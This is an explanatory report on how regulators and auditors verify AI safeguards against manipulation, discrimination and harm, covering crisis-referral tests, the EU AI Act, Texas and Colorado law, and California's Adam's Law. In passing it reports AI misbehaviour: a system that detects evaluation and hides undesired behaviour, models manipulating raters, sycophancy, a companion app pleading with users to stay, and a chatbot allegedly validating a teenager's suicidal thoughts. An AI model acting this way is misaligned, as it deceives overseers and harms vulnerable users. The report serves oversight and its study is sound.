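# Verifying safeguards against manipulation, discrimination and harm in AI systems

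## What does it mean to verify that an AI system protects its users?

Verifying user protection means using evidence to check whether an AI system meets stated requirements for how it treats people. This includes both people who use the system, such as a teenager talking to a chatbot, and people it assesses, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software. Laws, technical standards and voluntary schemes now call for companies to protect both groups with safeguards against manipulation, discrimination and other harm, and to show that these safeguards work. A safeguard is any technical measure, product setting or procedure meant to prevent or limit a harm. A system's operator is the company that makes it available, whether or not that company built the underlying model.

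Much of the vocabulary of verification comes from the certification of manufactured goods. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, a "specified requirement" is a stated need or expectation, and verification means confirming with objective evidence that a claim about meeting it is true. Verification applies to events that have already happened and results that have already been obtained. Claims about future use are instead subject to validation, which means confirming only that they are plausible. The difference matters for chatbots because a parent wants to know about next month's conversations, but all the evidence comes from earlier ones.

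### From a value to a conclusion

Nobody can test the value "do not manipulate users" as it stands, because two honest testers could disagree about whether a given reply breaks it. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) breaks such values down into criteria, then indicators, then observables, which a person can look at directly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes an assessment in two stages. Working from the top down, the assessor asks how much damage a failure could do, lists the risks of the particular application, sets objectives and derives criteria from them. Then, working from the bottom up, the assessor uses the company's measures and test results to argue that the system meets the criteria.

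Verification starts with a value and proceeds through a criterion, a safeguard and evidence to a conclusion. California's Adam's Law, a 2026 statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), provides a criterion for manipulation by companion chatbots, which are conversational systems that can sustain a relationship over many interactions. From July 2027, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop these chatbots from soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". A tester can look for such solicitations. The safeguard might be a filter on sales prompts, and the evidence might come from a few thousand scripted chats with the filter running. The conclusion might then be stated in an audit report.

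A second criterion, which is easier to follow from start to finish, is that the chatbot refers a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol that includes such a referral. Because the statute requires a protocol, it is somewhat unclear whether a single missed referral breaches it.

Verification can fail at any step, starting with the choice of a criterion that captures too little of the value. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In 99.7% of them, the chatbot's first reply contained a referral. The simulated user then declined ("No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you") and went on declining, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending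 outside help. The least persistent chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5, sustained a mean of 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, sustained 9.94. More persistence was not clearly better, because during the refusals Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 2% of its replies, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. A criterion based only on whether a referral happens does not distinguish between these two chatbots.

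A safeguard can also cover fewer cases than its criterion requires. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that adolescents often hint at suicide indirectly and give information gradually. A filter that catches only explicit statements would miss many of these adolescents, even if it caught those statements reliably.

The system that people test can also differ from the one that people use. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five chatbots, 100 times each, through the public app and again through the programming interface (API) that developers build on. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, 24.8% of API replies gave a direct answer, compared with 4.6% in the apps. Across all questions, though, Gemini answered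 directly slightly more often in its app. Nepal and colleagues tested through an API with no extra instructions, so their figures may not describe what a person sees on a phone. Cantor and colleagues' result can't be used to correct those figures, because they counted direct answers, not referrals.

Verification fails at the last step when readers think a result shows more than it does. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a conversation scores "green" if the grader finds no red flag in it. The scoring rules carry a warning that green does not necessarily mean adequate crisis support, but summary tables rarely include such warnings.

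### Documents, tests and audits

Documentation records what a company says it did, whether or not the company publishes it. A test measures what the system does on chosen inputs. In an audit, an examiner compares the evidence with criteria fixed in advance and reports whether it is sufficient. Poretschkin and colleagues build these distinctions into their catalogue by labelling each measure with the proof it needs: documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or some mixture. For a test, they ask for the set-up and the test data as well as the score.

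An operator might offer a policy document as proof that its chatbot makes crisis referrals. Outsiders can often read a document like this, because California already requires operators to publish details of their protocols. It shows that the company has decided to make referrals, and perhaps which hotline it uses and what triggers a referral. However detailed the document is, it cannot show that the chatbot actually makes the referrals.

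A test log comes closer to verifying that a system protects its users. It should hold the prompts, replies, scores, date and model version, and it shows how that version replied to those prompts. The reader still depends on the company for the choice of prompts and the completeness of the log. The reader also needs to know the scoring rule. Nepal and colleagues used a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's output, and told it to count even a passing mention such as "988 is always there if you need it" (988 is the US crisis line). The grader was also told to count advice to be near another person, and to answer yes in doubtful cases. This rule is looser than "refers the user to a crisis service". The difference hardly mattered here, because 99.8% of first referrals named a specific resource, but a reader who had only the headline percentage could not have known that.

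An auditor can remove some of this dependence by writing new wordings for the test, running them on the live product and scoring the replies independently. If the rate of referrals matches the log, it is much less likely that the company picked its best runs, that the log describes an older version, or that the safeguard recognises only the company's own test phrases. Poretschkin and colleagues hold that an assessment has a higher level of assurance, meaning that its conclusion deserves more confidence, when it uses independent tests than when it relies on the developer's results.

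The repeat has a statistical limit, though. A chatbot's replies vary, so the auditor compares rates rather than single replies. If 150 independent conversations show no missed referrals, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate for conversations of that kind is below about 2% (roughly 3 divided by 150). A 2% rate would still mean 20,000 missed referrals in a million such conversations.

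### Existing, operating and reducing harm

People often say that a safeguard "works" when they mean one of three things. *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, has assessors of security and privacy controls determine whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For crisis referrals, the three claims are that the operator has built the referral into its product, that a user in distress receives it, and that fewer users come to harm as a result. A policy document provides evidence mainly about the first claim, and a test log and an auditor's repeat of the test provide evidence about the second, but none of them shows whether fewer users come to harm.

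Evidence from outside AI gives reason to keep the third claim separate. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports a randomised trial of an online intervention that ended with a direct link to a helpline. The link was used by 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group, a difference well within chance. About two thirds of the people shown the link left the page without using it. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, includes a study of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. Of these, 41.9% followed through, though the reviewers rated the study at high risk of bias. Neither study involved a chatbot, so the percentages do not carry over to AI systems, but both support the broader point that many people who are referred to help do not go on to get it.

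Scripted conversations cannot measure that loss, because they involve no real user who could be helped. To show that a safeguard reduces harm, researchers need to compare what happened afterwards to real users who had it and similar users who did not. Such a study is hard to run for suicide, because the worst outcomes are rare and withholding a safeguard is hard to justify ethically. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested which ways of continuing the conversation best support people in seeking help.

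Legal wording can blur the three claims. Under Adam's Law, an auditor must report whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies that comply with the statute, which covers existence and operation. The report must also include documentation of the testing used to evaluate the "efficacy" of the operator's mitigations, but the statute does not define efficacy. One operator might take it to mean the share of conversations in which a referral appears, and another the share of users who reach a counsellor, yet their reports would look much alike.

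### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks itself or hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as does an employer that examines a vendor's hiring software before buying it. The Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails*, a voluntary standard, advises such customers to find out how their suppliers manage risk and to write what they agree into contracts. Consumer groups and regulators also count as second parties because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

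Independence makes an audit more credible. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and seldom share the results. But an independent audit can still rest on weak evidence. A third party who reads only the policy document learns less about a chatbot than an internal team that runs ten thousand conversations with it, and the internal team can usually see the code and training data as well. Some schemes combine external and internal assessment. Under Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026), the centre makes the initial assessment, and the company must then monitor itself at set intervals and confirm to the centre that it is doing so, which means the centre relies on the company's word for much of the later monitoring.

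### Who writes the criteria, and why some allow only yes or no

Legislatures write binding criteria, usually in general terms. Standards bodies write more detailed ones; ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to others. Label schemes keep their own lists, such as Digital Trust Label's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), which includes a section on "Fair User Interaction" that its auditors must apply. Civil-society groups implicitly set criteria whenever they design a test, and their choice of criteria can decide the result. The review of youth suicide risk describes tests by the consumer group Common Sense Media and others in which most chatbots gave young users crisis resources. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which posed as a 13-year-old and received harmful content 44% of the time. Both findings can be true because a chatbot can give a hotline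 number and harmful advice in the same conversation.

Organizations that write criteria also disagree about whether a system should simply pass or fail. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes certification schemes, argues for binary criteria (compliant or non-compliant) in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023). Its model is the financial audit, where common rules and outside examiners let the public compare companies. To prevent companies from diluting the criteria, ForHumanity writes them itself, and licensed certification bodies employ trained auditors to apply them. The company being audited takes no part in either.

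Poretschkin and colleagues grade systems instead, because their catalogue covers uses from photo tagging to visa decisions, and any fixed threshold would be too lax for some and too strict for others. They cite machine translation, where a recommended minimum on a common 100-point quality score is 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. An unmet criterion is recorded as a discrepancy and does not automatically fail the system. The assessor later weighs the discrepancy against the damage a failure could do, and may accept it if the company can plausibly show that meeting the criterion would create a shortfall elsewhere, as when a fairness requirement reduces accuracy. The German engineering association VDE has a similar label, which OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* says gives a final rating from A to G.

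The referral criterion shows the drawbacks of each approach. A binary version needs exact wording. Eight of the 2,550 conversations in the study by Nepal and colleagues fail if it reads "the first reply contains a referral", but none fail if it reads "the chatbot makes a referral at some point". Neither wording captures the wide differences after a refusal. A graded scale, such as the one in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which offers "best practice", "missed opportunity" and "actively damaging", could capture those differences if its rubric covered them, but somebody would then have to decide how many missed opportunities are too many. ForHumanity's approach settles most such decisions while the criteria are being drafted, before any particular company is under examination. Fraunhofer's leaves more of them to the assessor, who can take account of the case but has to decide while facing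 the company's arguments.

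## Which manipulation, discrimination and harm do the rules cover?

An examiner can apply a criterion, whether binary or graded, only if its terms have a settled meaning. Current laws define manipulation, discrimination and harm so differently that a single chatbot reply can break one law and fall outside the scope of another. The differences that matter most to someone gathering evidence are whether a rule depends on what the company intended or on what its system did, and how serious the harm has to be.

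### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices, starting with two kinds of manipulation. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only in August 2026. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the bans mean, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

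Article 5(1)(a) applies when an AI system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, and the distortion causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An examiner has to establish all three elements and a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm.

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like images that flash past too quickly to notice. The act also covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, and the Commission says this can include manipulation that nobody intended. A model can learn to manipulate from its training data, or from training on human ratings if manipulating the raters earns it better scores. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information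 with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Ordinary factual errors by a chatbot may not count if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Anyone who relies on tests should worry about one of the Commission's examples of deception, a system that detects when it is under evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards.

A distortion is material if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Authorities normally judge this by the average member of the affected group, though they can consider one particular person where the system tailors its influence to individuals. They need not show that the distortion has already happened. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants only to encourage healthy habits, but which pushes susceptible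 users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies regardless of the provider's intent if a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken suitable precautions.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an examiner need not show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that these groups are already less able to protect themselves. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and software that targets people in poor postcodes with predatory loans. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status can also count as specific social or economic situations. Loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience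 it, but exploiting it can still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Persuasion, flattery and engagement

Neither ban covers lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuaders are open about their aims, give people accurate information and leave them free to decide, while manipulation is usually covert and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, using software to read customers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to give them better support, is persuasion, but secretly reading their emotions to offer higher prices at a weak moment is manipulation. A language course may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

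PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* describes the work of the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who limits persuasion to logical reasoning, while the Commission also allows appeals to emotion. Under Antunes's definition, a tester could flag an emotional appeal from the transcript alone, but under the Commission's, the tester also has to find out what the user knew and whether they could still weigh the choice freely.

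Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is difficult to place under either definition. It is neither hidden nor an argument. Unearned praise for a business plan resembles a deceptive technique because it is misleading information. But such praise often leads to no particular decision, and if the user does, say, invest her savings in the plan, an examiner would still have to show that she did so because of the praise. The flattery may also be a by-product of training, which raises the questions of whether it was incidental and what precautions the provider took.

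Engagement design is harder still, because a product that people enjoy and one that they cannot stop using may share most of their features. The Commission gives two examples of companion apps. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users dependent on it and may lead to suicidal behaviour, which the Commission counts as psychological harm under the ban. The second uses human-like design and emotion-sensing technology to keep users more engaged, but it is outside the ban because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The apps differ mostly in their effects on users, so an examiner who inspected only the designs might not be able to tell which app was illegal.

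*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a Sciences Po law clinic and the European consumer organisation BEUC, reaches a similar view after tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It finds that Article 5 is of limited use against companion apps, partly because nobody has defined the relevant practices with enough certainty. The European Commission has so far left the wording unchanged. Its first review of the bans, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), concluded that Article 5 already covers the most harmful cases of addictive design and that companion apps need close monitoring.

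Other EU laws have lower thresholds. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decisions as a customer, even if they cause no significant harm. The Digital Services Act bans dark patterns, which are design choices that substantially impair a user's autonomy, decisions or choice. This ban applies only to online platforms, which may not include stand-alone chatbots. The Commission treats dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5 only when they are likely to cause significant harm.

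### Two other definitions of manipulation

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. It requires providers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large numbers of people, or the judgement of high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code includes persuasion, even though it is lawful under Article 5, because the code covers what a model could enable. A model that argues well could help somebody sway an election even if each message looked like fair argument on its own. An examiner would therefore test the model's capabilities and would not need to find a user it had harmed.

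Texas's rule is much narrower. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to another person or crime. The section is titled "Manipulation of human behavior", but it doesn't require deception or hidden influence, so open encouragement of suicide would qualify. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed, but it must prove the aim, which a transcript can suggest but rarely establish. The well-being chatbot that unintentionally drives users to a heart attack would probably not violate this section.

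### Discrimination: intent or effect

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means disadvantaging a protected group, without sufficient justification, through a rule or system that is neutral on its face. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma and certain test scores, which excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and had no demonstrated link to the work. The Court held these requirements unlawful without finding that the employer meant to discriminate.

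Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants partly on whether they have gaps in their employment, and shortlists 40% of the men and 28% of the women. This is disparate treatment if the employer chose that factor to keep women out. Even without that intent, it may be disparate impact, unless employment gaps predict how well people do the job. To prove disparate treatment, an examiner would look for the employer's reasons in design documents and messages, and might change only an applicant's sex to see whether the ranking changes. Here the ranking could stay the same even if the employer meant to exclude women, because the software never uses sex as an input. To prove disparate impact, the examiner would start from the two selection rates and then ask the employer to justify the factor.

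The Texas act bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, and adds that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. An examiner can still use a disparity as one piece of evidence among others, so the law firm Littler goes further than the wording when it reads the act as eliminating disparate impact as a theory of discrimination for AI. As Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out, state law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so the act mainly confirms that the prohibition still applies when AI is used.

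Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act in court. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may demand information such as the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the limitations it knows of and its safeguards. The act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so it is unclear whether a rejected job applicant could start this process. Companies have 60 days to cure a violation before the state can sue. A defendant that discovers its violation through testing has a defence against liability, and the text of that defence does not mention fixing the problem. The defence gives companies a reason to test, but an examiner can learn little from a record of testing about whether the discrimination stopped.

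Colorado's 2024 AI act, by contrast, would have required companies to use reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. After delays, the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state repealed and replaced it that May. Morrison Foerster (2026) conclude that the 2024 act will never take effect. As of early December 2026, the replacement, SB 26-189, is not in force either. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

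The new law, SB 26-189, applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. It does not require companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Companies must tell people about the tools, and people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of such tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Companies can still be liable under other laws against discrimination, and according to Holland & Knight (2026) the new law voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of these tools. An examiner checking compliance would mostly read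 notices and follow up requests for review, so a company could pass even if its software shortlisted far fewer women than men.

European law calls the two kinds of discrimination direct and indirect, and EU equality law prohibits both in employment. The AI Act's manipulation bans cover little of this area. In the Commission's view, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit their vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). The Commission takes a different view if the designers deliberately target them, including through a proxy such as postcodes, or if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, but does not correct it. In the second case, an examiner would need to establish when the provider learned of the bias, and an internal test report could be the best evidence.

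### How much harm, and of what kind

The main harms under Article 5(1)(a) are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The act does not define "significant" harm, so the Commission suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Fatal injuries qualify, but bruises normally do not. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking also falls below the threshold, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But small effects can add up, and psychological harm in particular may accumulate for a long time before anyone notices it. Financial harm is easier to measure, though the Commission has yet to see how national authorities will decide when a loss from an AI-assisted scam is large enough.

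That list does not include privacy. In its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents and set aside almost half because they fell outside the AI Act or were sufficiently covered by other EU laws. Many of these were privacy violations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act can still cover privacy indirectly. For example, the Commission's guidelines describe a game that uses a brain-sensing headset to extract bank details or intimate information from its players, which would fall under Article 5(1)(a) if it caused them significant harm. For most chatbots, though, an examiner would check the handling of personal data against the GDPR, and could find a breach without showing any further harm to the user.

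A harm must also be reasonably likely. To judge this, the Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. Harm does not count if it comes from causes outside the system that the company could neither foresee nor control, such as events in the user's own life that bring on a depression. This test is hard to apply to companion apps because people may turn to them when they are already unhappy, and their later distress could come from the app, their circumstances or both.

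### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Commission concluded that the manipulation bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover AI systems that people used to make sexual images of others without their consent, because these systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The EU has since added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

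These bans are much easier to turn into tests. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider breaks them if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result of the system's design, users can obtain it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. A deployer is liable only if it uses the system to make such material. To test a provider's compliance, an examiner can try to produce prohibited output, record which attempts succeed, and check whether the provider corrects the failures it learns about. Nobody has to prove that a victim suffered significant harm or changed their behaviour. Testing for child abuse material needs special legal care. For a deployer, the examiner again has to look for evidence of purpose.

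The same package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit. The duties cover matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards for demonstrating compliance were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new deadline will generally be covered only if their providers substantially modify them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer could therefore still be using an older hiring system in 2028 that never had to meet the requirements.

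The amendments also let companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that companies may do this only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate. The change removes one obstacle to measuring indirect discrimination, since a company that does not know its applicants' ethnicity cannot easily compare how its software treats different ethnic groups. But Orrick notes that the change does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

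### A companion app that pleads

In a hypothetical case, a lonely, recently divorced man in his forties talks to a companion app every evening. Whenever he types good night, the character replies that it hates being left alone and begs him to stay a little longer, and he usually does. The table applies the definitions to this case, assuming for comparison that each law covers the app.

| Rule | Does the plea fall under it? | Evidence that would help decide |
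|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly, if significant harm is likely | The plea's effect on his decisions, and signs of harm over months |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, if loneliness is his only vulnerability | His age, any disability, and his social and economic situation |
| EU unfair commercial practices law | Quite possibly | The plea's likely effect on an average consumer's decisions |
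| EU Code of Practice | Not as a single conversation | Tests of what the underlying model could do at scale |
| Texas ban on manipulation | No, because staying in a chat is not self-harm, violence or crime | Records of what the company was aiming at |
| Discrimination law | Not on these facts | Comparisons of how the app treats different groups |

California's Adam's Law would not help him either, because its rule on relationship-based sales pitches protects children and concerns purchases.

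Article 5(1)(a) is the hardest to apply. The plea is visible, so it is not subliminal, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and cannot resist. Company records might show that the operator chose the farewell messages because they lengthened conversations, which would be good evidence of a manipulative objective. Without such records, an examiner could compare users who receive the plea with similar users who receive an ordinary goodbye. If the first group stays longer, the plea has an effect, but that alone would not prove that it impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Some people may stay because they are enjoying the conversation, so it would help to ask them afterwards whether they had wanted to leave.

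The examiner would then have to connect the plea to significant harm. Twenty minutes of lost sleep is not enough, but a year of lost sleep, neglected friendships and growing dependence might be. The examiner would need to follow many users over time, ideally with a comparison group, to separate the app's effect from that of the divorce. If the user were 15 instead, Article 5(1)(b) would become relevant, and the examiner would no longer have to show an impaired decision, though significant harm would still be necessary.

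Much of this evidence sits in private conversations. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that enforcing the existing rules will be nearly impossible unless somebody systematically monitors manipulative and addictive design. Enforcing consumer law takes less of this evidence. An authority could open test accounts, say good night repeatedly and record the replies. It would still have to show that the plea was likely to affect a consumer's decision as a customer, such as whether to keep using the service. But it could rely on its own judgement of how people typically react, because the average-consumer test is not statistical. It also would not have to wait for anyone to come to significant harm.

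## What safeguards are companies expected to build?

Most of the laws described so far define a harm and leave companies to work out how to prevent it. Adam's Law, California's statute on children and companion chatbots, also lists safeguards that companies must build. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

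### Who and what the law covers

The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably includes some general-purpose assistants that nobody markets as companions. That breadth fits the case behind the law, in which Raine first turned to ChatGPT for help with his maths homework (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids From Technology*, 2026). Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants fall outside the definition. The law also exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education or that employers offer only to their own staff.

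Most of the duties apply only to operators that admit users under 18. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which does not admit them, negotiated its way out of the bill. The final text still requires companies that exclude minors to check ages and publish a description of how they do so.

The news organisation CalMatters (2026) reproduces the statute, which defines four "covered harms" that a child's use of a chatbot might cause:

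- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- discrimination that violates state or federal law

Operators must assess these risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that three of the four harms follow familiar legal standards, but called the fourth, psychological harm, nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience. The phrase "a reasonable child" also fits the law's purpose poorly, because the children most at risk from a chatbot may react quite differently from an average child.

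### The safeguards the law names

A child's account must start with protective settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. By default, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications are off, each session is limited to one hour, and total use across all of the operator's chatbots is limited to two hours a day. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can reopen old conversations if the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile, and the operator can turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its other protections.

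Operators also need a documented crisis protocol that gives a child timely support within the service and a clear referral to a crisis line or similar service. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It can notify a parent only if this does not endanger the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so. An operator that chooses the crisis line need not tell a parent unless it learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The stricter draft that the committee analysed required operators, by default, to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm.

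The longest list concerns what the chatbot says. Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards a child. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, producing sexual material, or discouraging a child from taking a health worry to an adult. Many of the others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or human, claiming a special understanding of the child, and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They also include discouraging breaks, flattering the child excessively, and helping the child hide the conversations from parents. None of the 14 concerns discrimination, which is also a covered harm, so operators have to devise their own safeguards against it.

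Adam's Law requires operators to take "reasonable measures", so one harmful reply does not by itself prove a violation. An examiner also has to ask what the operator did to prevent it. AB 1064, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, would instead have kept children from using any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours. He feared that it would amount to a ban, and he had a point, because almost any language model can produce a harmful reply under enough pressure.

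Operators must provide a public channel through which third parties, such as teachers or relatives, can report child-safety incidents, and the state attorney general must open another for consumers by January 2028. These reports can reveal failures that testers didn't think to test for, but only if somebody sees the conversation. The earlier draft would have let people read other people's reports to the operator. The final law omits this provision, so outsiders may not be able to tell how many similar complaints the operator has received.

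Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, without having to prove harm. If an operator negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue for damages over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, the protective settings, the notices that the chatbot is an AI or the 14 behaviours, but not over a missing incident channel. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

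### How the main safeguards work

**Training.** A language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good replies. To teach it to refuse or redirect, they include conversations in which a user asks about, say, ways to self-harm, and they reward replies that decline, show concern and point to help. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers but doesn't give it a fixed rule, so a fictional framing or a very long conversation can draw out an answer that a direct question would not. Training on human ratings can also make the model more flattering, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Developers can show an examiner their training examples and their instructions to raters, but nobody can find a rule about self-harm by inspecting the finished model, so the examiner has to rely mostly on how the model behaves.

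**Written behaviour rules.** Operators also write instructions for the model. Some guide its training, and others go into the system prompt, a text that the model receives at the start of each conversation and that users normally do not see. An operator might adapt a general model to a teenager by adding the line "this user is under 18, so do not role-play romance". Such rules are inexpensive and quick to change, but the model may follow them inconsistently, especially if it is also instructed to play a devoted girlfriend. An examiner can compare a dated set of rules with the 14 behaviours in an afternoon to see what the operator told the model to do.

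A **classifier** is a separate model that reads the conversation and scores it for a particular risk. If the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen, the product can block a reply, show a crisis line or alert a person. This catches some of the cases that the main model handles badly. Lowering the threshold flags more children in danger, but also more teenagers who are joking or writing a story. A classifier that scores each message separately can also miss the gradual, indirect hints that adolescents often give. Classifiers produce records of scores, thresholds and timestamps, which let an examiner replay old conversations through the same version. The examiner should also ask for a sample of conversations that the classifier did *not* flag, because any cases it missed will be among them.

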